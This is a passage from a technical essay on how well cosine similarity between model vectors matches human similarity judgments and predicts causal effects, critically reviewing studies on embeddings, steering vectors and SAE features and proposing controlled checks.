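Equal weights give Austria a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both Sweden and Hungary. Weights of 3 and 1 give 0.87 for Sweden and 0.50 for Hungary, and swapping the weights reverses the order. Because such a model can fit almost any answer, the weights have to be set independently of the similarity judgments. Tversky did this by asking separate groups to sort the four countries into two pairs. When the set included Poland, 60% paired Austria with Sweden, and when it included Norway instead, 96% paired Austria with Hungary. *Respects for Similarity* discusses the more general concern that, if the weights depend on task and context, there is no single answer to how similar two things are. A neighbour list computed with one fixed inner product reflects only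 one set of weights.

Conditional probabilities supply direction. One can convert the cosines from x to all its candidates into probabilities:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\cos(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_z e^{\cos(x,z)/\tau}}$$

Suppose "leopard" has a cosine of 0.8 with "tiger" and 0.5 with "lion" and "cat", while "tiger" has a cosine of 0.8 with all three of the others. With τ = 0.1, the probability of going from "leopard" to "tiger" is 0.91, but the probability of going from "tiger" to "leopard" is only 0.33. This agrees with word associations, where people are more likely to answer "leopard" with "tiger" than "tiger" with "leopard". It doesn't explain Tversky's Austria result, because replacing one candidate changes the sum in the denominator but not the ratio between two other candidates. In Tversky's data, the ratio of Sweden to Hungary fell from 1.4 to 0.2.

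The vector lengths that the cosine discards can also be used to make a similarity score directional. In the earlier example, North Korea has seven features, China has 13, and they share five. Each country can be represented by a vector with a 1 for every feature it has. Dividing the dot product by the squared length of the first vector then gives 5/7 = 0.71 for North Korea to China and 5/13 = 0.38 for China to North Korea. Both scores are cases of another of Tversky's formulas, the ratio model. They differ only because the vectors have different lengths. The cosine is their geometric mean, 5/√(7 × 13) = 0.52. The same step makes no sense for SAE decoder vectors, because their length is set by convention.

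### How well current models agree with people

Recent results with ordinary cosines are modest, partly because people disagree with each other. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) had 115 people make 25 choices each between two pairs of items, picking the pair whose items seemed more similar. Each pair was two words, two images, or one of each. Li and colleagues took the words from SimLex-999 and paired them at random. They computed the cosines with 12 embedding models and counted how often people chose the pair with the higher cosine. Guessing would give 0.5.

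The seven text models, which were tested only on words, scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The five multimodal models, which embed both images and text, averaged between 0.52 and 0.57 across the three kinds of comparison. They did best on images alone, at 0.59 to 0.64, and worst on words alone, where some scored below 0.5.

People were hardly better at predicting each other's choices. When exactly two people judged the same comparison, they made the same choice in 52.8% of 161 cases. Kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.056 for those cases and 0.077 where exactly three people had judged. Because people agreed so little, no model can be expected to match their answers well.

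However, the kappas come almost entirely from comparisons involving both words and images. These 672 comparisons received 917 judgments, or 1.4 each. The 100 comparisons between pairs of words received 919 judgments, about nine each, so hardly any can be among the cases with two or three judges. For comparisons with six or more judgments, nearly all of which used only words or only images, the variances Li and colleagues report imply that two people agreed about 60% of the time.

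From the rate A at which two people agree, one can work out a limit for any model. A model that always predicts the majority view matches a single person's choice with a probability of at most

$$\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{A-\frac12}{2}}$$

The limit is 0.62 for A = 0.528 and 0.72 for A = 0.60, which would put the best text model, at 0.69, close to the limit. These limits apply if the score counts agreement with individual choices, as Li and colleagues define it in one place. Elsewhere they use the majority's choice. The majority among nine people is much more predictable than any one of them, so the limit would then be about 0.93. The text models could therefore be slightly or considerably below the limit, depending on which scoring was used. With only 100 word comparisons, each score also has a standard error of up to 0.05, so most of the ranking among the text models is uncertain.

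The result also applies less directly to neighbour lists because the word pairs were chosen at random. Most random pairs are unrelated, and people have little basis for judging which of two unrelated pairs is more similar. A neighbour list contains only the few most similar pairs, on which people may agree much more.

Longer texts raise a different problem, because one cosine has to cover everything in them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three people rated 90 pairs of chatbot answers to the same question for overall similarity, then for similarity in meaning and in form. The cosine of whole-answer embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings for meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised it to 0.606. Even BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, reached 0.538. The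 single vector seems to reflect the topic, which both answers share, more than the particular points they make. One pair had a cosine of 0.852, but people rated its similarity 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

The gap between 0.417 and 0.606 is probably real, since it is about 2.5 standard errors by a rough calculation that allows for both scores using the same 90 pairs. The cosine had no significant correlation with the ratings for form (0.140), although form affected people's overall judgments even after accounting for meaning. Someone who calls two texts "similar" because of their cosine should therefore specify that they mean similar in subject.

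For single concepts, old static vectors match human judgments surprisingly well. Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 language models with the THINGS data, using 128 of its objects. They asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "which is more similar to a lion, a banjo or a car?" and fitted 30-dimensional vectors to the answers. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a good match with people. Because the vectors were fitted to answers rather than taken from hidden states, this doesn't show that instruction tuning improves the cosines inside the models. They also tested vectors from fastText, a relative of word2vec, directly, and found a notably high match for a model so much smaller than the others. Across the language models, typical and concrete objects matched human judgments better than words with several meanings, which is a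 reason to trust a neighbour list for "banjo" more than one for "bank".

### When the cosine misses what the vectors contain

A low correlation with human judgments can mean that the vectors lack the relevant information, or that the cosine gives it too little weight. Taroni, Moncla and Laforest (2026) give an example in *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective*. They had 35 colleagues sort 30 sentences from Jules Verne's *Around the World in Eighty Days* into piles by the spatial relation described. Each sentence contained a French spatial preposition such as *dans* (in) or *vers* (towards). The similarity of two sentences was the share of people who put them in the same pile.

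The cosine between the prepositions' hidden states, taken from the language model XLM-RoBERTa after standardizing, had a rank correlation of only 0.079 with these similarities. Taroni and colleagues then learned a matrix P that projects each hidden state F into a few dimensions, and predicted the similarity as

$$\widehat{\text{sim}}_{ij}=(PF_i)^\top(PF_j)=F_i^\top\,(P^\top P)\,F_j$$

This is another inner product, with M = PᵀP, chosen this time to fit people's answers.

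| Method | Rank correlation with the piles |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.079 |
| Ridge regression on pairwise features | 0.647 |
| Projection to 1 dimension | 0.263 |
| Projection to 5 dimensions | 0.780 |
| Projection to 20 dimensions | 0.749 |
| Projection to 100 dimensions | 0.578 |

The projection may have memorised the human judgments. The hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a projection to five has 20,480 adjustable numbers, while 30 sentences form only 435 pairs. Taroni and colleagues tested on held-out data, and the decline at 100 dimensions shows that the test penalised overfitting. But they don't specify the crucial detail of whether they held out sentences or pairs of sentences.

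If the study held out pairs, each sentence still appeared in about 24 of the pairs used for fitting. Thirty vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so a matrix can send them to any thirty points. The fitting could then place each sentence at whatever point in five dimensions best suited its 24 known similarities, and predict the other five from there. Thirty random vectors would work just as well, because the hidden states would serve only to identify the sentences. A score of 0.78 would then show that the similarities from people's piles fit in five dimensions, but it would not be evidence about XLM-RoBERTa. Holding out whole sentences prevents this, since the projection must then place a sentence using only its hidden state.

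Many of the cards share a preposition, and Taroni and colleagues acknowledge that shared words may have influenced the sorting. If people put two sentences together because both contained *dans*, a projection that merely recognised the word would score well. The researchers also chose the 30 sentences by clustering the hidden states and taking one from each cluster, which gives good coverage but leaves out most of the pairs with high cosines. The plain cosine's 0.079 is therefore probably lower than it would be for a random set of sentences.

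Peter and colleagues found that it takes eight or more dimensions to reproduce, without much loss, how musicians sort words that describe piano performances, so there is nothing special about five dimensions either.

### Odd-one-out choices and image models

The evidence for fitted projections is much stronger for images, because researchers have tested them on new images and new tasks. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) scores an image model on triplets from THINGS. The model's odd one out is the image left after pairing the two with the most similar vectors, and the score is how often people picked the same image. A linear transformation fitted to human choices raised this score substantially on images not used in the fitting. It also improved agreement with two other collections, in which people had arranged images by similarity. Memorising the answers for particular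 images could not have produced these gains. The untransformed vectors must already have contained much of the information people use to judge similarity, but weighted differently.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) changes the image models themselves. Its researchers fitted a teacher model to human odd-one-out choices, used it to label a much larger set of triplets, and trained other models on those labels. The ordinary cosine between the trained models' representations matches human judgments more closely, but partly because the models were trained to match them, so this agreement is no longer evidence about what the original network had learned.

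Text embeddings can match human judgments about images more closely than image embeddings do. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used data from eight people who had arranged 100 photographs by similarity. They had several models describe each photograph, embedded the descriptions with language models that had never processed an image, and used RSA to compare the cosine distances with the arrangements. The embeddings of some descriptions matched the arrangements more closely than any of the image models tested. The best combination came close to the lower noise ceiling, which is usually the average correlation between one person's arrangement and the mean of the others'.

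People apparently arrange photographs largely by what is in them, and a good description contains most of that. Embedding models trained to compare texts did better than those trained only to predict the next word. The match was best in the layers past the middle of the network, so a neighbour list from the last layer may be further from human judgment than one from a few layers earlier. The comparison with image models calls for caution because Bavaresco and colleagues used whichever layer matched each person best, and a network with more layers has more chances to match well by luck.

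### Running the comparison

Checking a particular neighbour list against human judgments takes less effort than these studies, because people need to judge only the listed neighbours. For example, a researcher with vectors for 300 concepts could ask people whether each concept's ten nearest neighbours make sense.

1. **Choose the relation.** Ask one group which of two words is more similar in kind to "bridge", and another group which is more closely associated with it. One of the two words is a neighbour from the list and the other is a non-neighbour that is about equally common, since word frequency affects cosines separately from meaning. Nobody who answers should know which is which.
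2. **Estimate the human limit.** Have about ten people answer each question and compute how often two of them agree. If they agree 68% of the time, the formula above gives a limit of 0.80 for predicting a single person's choice. State whether the score uses single choices or majorities.
3. **Hold out concepts.** Before fitting any projection or weights to the answers, set aside some concepts together with every question that mentions them. Fit the same kind of projection to random vectors as a control.
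4. **Report both scores.** Give the result for the plain cosine and for the fitted version, each next to the limit and the control.

Suppose the plain cosine matches people's choices 70% of the time when they judge association and 53% when they judge similarity. With a limit of 0.80, the neighbour list is a fair guide to what people associate and a poor guide to what they consider alike. If a projection fitted to the similarity judgments reaches 66% on held-out concepts, while random vectors stay at 50%, the vectors contain information about similarity in kind. The plain neighbour list for "bridge" would still put "toll" ahead of "viaduct", and anyone who publishes a list reordered by the projection should label it as fitted to human judgments.

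## Whether nearness predicts what the network does

A network may use the directions for "ferry" and "bridge" quite differently, even if people agree that the two belong close together. Testing this requires adding each direction to the hidden states, or removing it, and comparing the effects on the output. The angle between two directions doesn't reliably predict how similar their effects are, since close vectors can have different effects and distant ones can have the same effect.

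### Components that later layers ignore

Suppose we add a small vector v to a hidden state. The scores of the next tokens then change by roughly Jv, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) holds the rate at which each score responds to each entry of the hidden state. If Ju = 0 for some other vector u, the later layers ignore u, and

$$J(v+u)=Jv+Ju=Jv$$

Adding u changes the vector's angle but not its effect. If u is at right angles to v and r times as long, the cosine between the old vector and the new one is

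$$\cos(v,\,v+u)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

In the table, u is ignored, at right angles to v and equally long.

| Pair of vectors | Cosine | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| v and v + u | 0.71 | Identical |
| v and v + 3u | 0.32 | Identical |
| v + 3u and v − 3u | −0.80 | Identical |
| 3u + v and 3u − v | 0.80 | Opposite |

The last pair would appear as close neighbours on any list. The inner product M = JᵀJ, which compares the vectors' effects instead of the vectors themselves, would correct all four rows. But J changes from input to input, so a component that has no effect in one sentence may have one in the next.

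It is less clear how much a real network discards. A single attention head in Llama 3.1 8B reads the 4,096-dimensional residual stream through matrices with 128 rows, so each matrix discards all but at most 128 dimensions. But the network has many heads, and the residual stream carries every added vector forward to the output matrix, whose rows normally span the space. Many directions should therefore have weak effects, but few should have none.

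### Are steering vectors interchangeable?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a network ignores so many components of a steering vector that we can't infer from the vector's success which direction represents a concept. They tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector, added a random vector at right angles to it, and had classifiers score the outputs on 100 new prompts. On average, the scores with and without the random vector differed by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They treat differences below 0.2 as equivalent.

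The random vector in this test had length 1, while v kept its own length. If v has length 10, the cosine between v and the altered vector is 0.995, so the test hardly changes v's direction.

An appendix reports the more useful version, in which the random vector is as long as v. The random vector moved the token scores 85–105% as much as v did in Qwen, and 54–84% as much in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath read these numbers as support for equivalence, because replacing v with a random vector moved the scores even further. The addition moved the scores between 0.47 and 0.73 times as far as the replacement did. But replacing v removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects are equally large and unrelated, the replacement moves the scores √2 times as far as the addition, so the ratio is 0.71 even in a network that ignores nothing. Four of the five Qwen ratios are between 0.71 and 0.73,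 and the fifth is 0.67.

The estimate that the network ignores most of the space is unreliable because it is based on the number of directions in which activations vary over 200 prompts. Those 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, however many the network uses. A network can also respond strongly to a direction in which its activations rarely vary.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared v with a vector at a large angle to it, the top principal component of the activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Steering with the two vectors gave classifier scores that differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations in eight of ten cases, and by 0.23 and 0.25 in the other two. This would be striking if both vectors steer well, but it would also happen if neither has much effect. Telling these possibilities apart requires comparing each vector with no steering, using the same measure.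 The algebra of ignored components is right, but these experiments don't establish how often distant steering vectors have the same effect.

### Orthogonal vectors that hold the same information

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, also found that the angle between two embeddings of a sentence did not reliably predict whether they would perform similarly. They compared the average of the sentence's token vectors with the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence. In Electra and DeBERTa, the two vectors were nearly at right angles, yet linear classifiers trained on each had similar average scores across 216 tasks in grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning. In RoBERTa, the two vectors were close, but the scores differed widely on several tasks.

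Offsets that are the same for every sentence can produce the Electra result. Suppose the two vectors for a sentence are m + s and m′ + s, where s has length 1 and holds the information about the sentence. The offsets m and m′ each have length 3 and are at right angles to each other and to s. The cosine between the two vectors is then 1/10, although a classifier that reads only s does equally well on both. Centring each kind of vector separately would raise the cosine to 1.

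Something like this probably happens in Electra. Nastase and Merlo trained a small network to recognise a sentence's phrase structure from one kind of vector and tested it on the others. It still worked, so the information lies in much the same place in all three. (DeBERTa's vectors gave poor results on this task to begin with.)

The RoBERTa result is harder to interpret because some classifiers may have failed to train. On several two-way grammar tasks, the classifier for the special token scored about 0.34, which is worse than guessing. None of these tests intervenes on the model, and a new classifier can extract information that the model's later layers never use.

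### Detecting a property and controlling it

Two directions can detect the same property without being close to each other or to a direction that controls it. Suppose the hidden states for one class of text cluster around (1, 1) and those for another around (−1, −1). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate the classes perfectly, and their cosine is zero. If later layers use only the second coordinate, adding (0, 1) changes the output but adding (1, 0) doesn't.

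In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B with 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. They built one direction as a difference in means. They built another by hand, subtracting the output matrix rows for confident openers such as "The" from those for cautious openers such as "Unfortunately". Both directions separated the invented from the real almost perfectly, but their cosine was 0.11. Adding the hand-built direction to the residual stream cut fabricated answers from about 70% to 40%, while adding the difference in means made the model fabricate more. An SAE feature that was active for 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones had no effect on refusals, even at 50 times its normal strength.

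Perfect separation in 2,304 dimensions means little unless the questions are new. The difference in means would separate two sets of 50 pure-noise vectors, spread evenly over all dimensions, by nearly ten standard deviations. Galeone and colleagues tested a logistic classifier on held-out questions, and it also separated the two sets perfectly, so the model clearly represents the distinction. The difference in means would need to pass the same test to count as a perfect detector.

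They also built a refusal direction from the output matrix, and its cosine with the hand-built detector was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. They take this consistency for a regularity of language models, but the word lists explain most of it. "I" is on the positive side of both directions, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If every row of the output matrix were at right angles to every other and equally long, this overlap alone would give

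$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}-\tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{0.4}\,\sqrt{0.5}}\approx 0.11$$

All four models used the same lists, so their agreement adds little.

The interventions are better evidence than the cosines. For comparison, Galeone and colleagues studied whether the model wraps JSON output in a code fence. They subtracted the row for the fence marker from the row for an opening brace. The resulting direction detected the habit, and adding it removed the fence from every answer. None of 100 random directions of the same length did so. But a difference-in-means direction for the same habit was nearly at right angles to this one. Separately built directions therefore had cosines near chance both for this behaviour, which the researchers controlled completely, and for one they controlled only partly. They rightly conclude that the cosine between a detector and a control direction can't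 predict whether a behaviour is steerable.

### Links between features in successive layers

For SAE features, *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* compares cosines with measured effects on a large scale. Its main experiment covers one layer of Pythia-160M. Each candidate link is a triple: a feature s in the residual stream after layer 7, an update feature u in the output of layer 8's feed-forward block, and a target feature t in the residual stream after layer 8. The study scored each triple by how much more active t is when s and u occur together than their separate influences would predict:

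$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[t\mid s,u]-\mathbb{E}[t\mid s]-\mathbb{E}[t\mid u]+\mathbb{E}[t]}{\mathrm{std}(t)}$$

The researchers dropped triples with too little data, which left 262,735. At positions where s and u were both active, they removed u's contribution from the block's output and measured the change in t. They called a change strong if it was at least two of t's standard deviations. The last row of the table follows from the others by subtraction.

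| Cosine of u's and t's decoders | Triples | Strong effects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% |
| At least 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% |
| At least 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% |
| Below 0.7 | 259,524 | 35,871 | 13.8% |

A cosine of 0.7 or more raises the chance of a strong effect almost fivefold, while a lower one reduces it only from 14.5% to 13.8%. In 88% of strong effects, the cosines between u and t and between s and t were both below 0.7. A high cosine therefore helps predict a strong effect, but a lower one does little to rule one out.

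The design itself accounts for many of the low-cosine links. Removing u takes its decoder vector d_u times its activation z_u out of the residual stream. As long as t stays among the active features, its activation then changes by

$$z_u\,(w_t\cdot d_u)$$

where w_t is t's encoder vector. The decoder of t doesn't appear in this formula. Encoders and decoders often point in different directions, so the cosine between d_u and w_t would be a fairer predictor, and nobody should expect the decoder cosine to find every link.

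The threshold for a strong effect is also easy to reach for rare features. If a feature has an activation of 5 on one token in a thousand and is otherwise inactive, its standard deviation over all tokens is 0.16, so a change of 0.32 counts as strong, even though it is about 6% of the feature's activation when active. Several triples can also share the same u and t, so the 38,125 effects are not separate discoveries. Finally, the target is another feature in the same layer, and the test doesn't measure the effect on the model's output.

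The result for Gemma 3 4B is weaker. The researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-scoring triples out of 231,198 and found 12,139 strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of these and below 0.4 in 18.9%. The 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between u and t included 68% of the strong effects. The 30,000 with the highest cosine between s and t included 14%, and a random choice would have included 13%. Decoder cosine with the update feature was a decent guide in this model, at least among links that already scored highly. The researchers did not test the other 200,000 or so triples, so the share of all strong links that this cosine would miss is unknown.

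In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used cosine similarity between decoder vectors to trace features through Gemma 2 2B. For a feature in the residual stream, they looked for the closest decoder vector in the layer below and in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. They then removed the matching feature and checked whether the original one switched off. It did so much more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed one picked at random from the five closest.

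So the ranking at the top of a neighbour list carries causal information. But the comparison group also consisted of near neighbours, so the result doesn't show how often a distant feature would have had the same effect. The most influential matches came from the residual stream in the layer below. This is expected, because the residual stream passes vectors on, and the two matched features may largely describe the same vector before and after one layer.

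### Agreement among the examples of one concept

Cosine has been better at predicting whether a steering vector will work at all. A difference-in-means vector equals the average difference between paired examples, one with the behaviour and one without it. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured directional agreement as the mean cosine between the individual differences and their average. Across 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, steering had larger average effects and backfired on fewer inputs when directional agreement was higher. It backfired on 3% to 50% of inputs, depending on the behaviour.

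If the differences all have the same length and an average cosine of ρ with each other, a large sample gives

$$\text{agreement}\approx\sqrt{\rho}\approx\frac{\text{length of the steering vector}}{\text{length of one difference}}$$

Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. This means the most steerable behaviours had an agreement of about 0.5 and a ρ of 0.25, while the least steerable had an agreement of less than 0.25 and a ρ of less than 0.06.

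The main problem here is that the average describes few of the individual cases, not that the estimate is noisy. Even with ρ = 0.06, the average vector from 250 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.94 with the average from another 250 pairs.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the test to six models and 38 datasets. Agreement had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.82 with steerability, which the paper defines as how fast the model's preference for the desired answer grows with the steering multiplier. In artificial data with a known true direction, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well the average recovered that direction.

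Vector length may inflate the correlations in the language models. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so the steering vector is shorter and the same multiplier gives a weaker push. This can't explain the cases in Braun where steering backfired, because shortening a vector weakens its push without reversing it. Giving all the vectors the same length would show how much of the correlation in the other cases remains.

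Directional agreement compares examples of one concept, so it doesn't show whether two neighbouring concepts have similar effects. It also doesn't predict how a single input will respond to steering. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered models towards 100 concepts and recorded, for each input, the steering strength at which the concept first appeared in the output. In Gemma 2B, these strengths were no more alike for inputs with similar difference vectors than for other inputs (a correlation of −0.034).

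Gao and colleagues also shrank the part of the steering vector that was at right angles to an input's own difference vector. The concept then appeared only at higher strengths, and the output stayed coherent for longer, so that part clearly affected the output. But shrinking it also shortened the whole vector, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change came from the direction of the reduced part or from the loss of overall strength.

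Averages can hide such differences between inputs. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a filled-in answer. Cosine similarities between pairs of these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet their average effects were similar, and most formats succeeded and failed on the same behaviours. Their effects on individual inputs matched much less closely, and for some pairs of formats the correlation was negative.

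### A causal check for two neighbours

Testing a pair such as "bridge" and "ferry" requires adding each direction to the same inputs, at the same layer and token positions and with the same length. It helps to state that length as a percentage of the hidden state's length. The values that worked for Galeone and colleagues ranged from 2% in a Qwen model to 21% in Gemma. Testing several lengths is better than testing one, because large additions can break the output in ways unrelated to either concept.

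For each input x, let Δ_a(x) be the list of changes in the token scores after adding direction a, minus their average, since raising every score equally has no effect on the probabilities. The similarity of two directions' effects is then

$$S(a,b)=\text{average over } x \text{ of } \cos\big(\Delta_a(x),\Delta_b(x)\big)$$

Taking the cosine separately for each input, before averaging, prevents the problem with Braun's prompt formats.

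Galeone and colleagues show why the comparison has to use the same inputs. Steering with their hand-built detector, rotated 15 degrees towards the refusal direction, raised refusals of questions about plausible-sounding inventions to 60%, from 13% without steering. They didn't try the unrotated detector on those questions. In a smaller trial with both, the rotated version led to 18 refusals out of 20 and the unrotated one to 17.

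Random directions of the same length are a control for the effect of disturbing the network at all. A hundred is reasonable, although if none of them has an effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Features from the same dictionary with a low cosine are a stricter control, because dictionary features tend to affect the output more than random vectors do.

A high-cosine pair needs one more control. If a and b have length 1 and a cosine of c, then b contains c times a, and this shared part alone makes their effects similar. One can imitate it by mixing a with a random unit vector r at right angles to it:

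$$b'=c\,a+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;r$$

Suppose c is 0.6, and a moves the scores twice as far as r, in a perpendicular direction. The mixture's effect then has 1.2 units in the direction of a's effect and 0.8 in the direction of r's, so S is 1.2/√(1.2² + 0.8²) = 0.83. A neighbour with a cosine of 0.6 can have effects very similar to those of "bridge" even if the rest of it is noise.

The table gives invented results for the bridge direction.

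| Direction compared with "bridge" | Cosine | Similarity of effects |
|---|---|---|
| "Bridge" estimated from other texts | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| "Ferry" | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mixtures of "bridge" and random directions | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Other concepts with a low cosine | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Random directions | 0.00 | 0.03 |

"Ferry" acts like "bridge" here, but only as much as its overlap with "bridge" guarantees. A value of 0.95 would mean that the remaining part of "ferry" also has bridge-like effects, while 0.40 would mean that this part changes the output in a different way, and that the neighbour list had grouped two directions that the network uses differently.

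Adding an SAE feature's decoder vector tests only what the feature writes, so comparing two features also requires removing each one where it is naturally active and recording how often they are active together.

The check should include some directions that are not on the neighbour list. In TaxiGPT, the best candidates would be intersections with the same legal moves but a low cosine similarity. In a language model, they might be concepts that usually precede the same words. If one of these is closer to "bridge" in its effects than "ferry" is, the neighbour list is incomplete.
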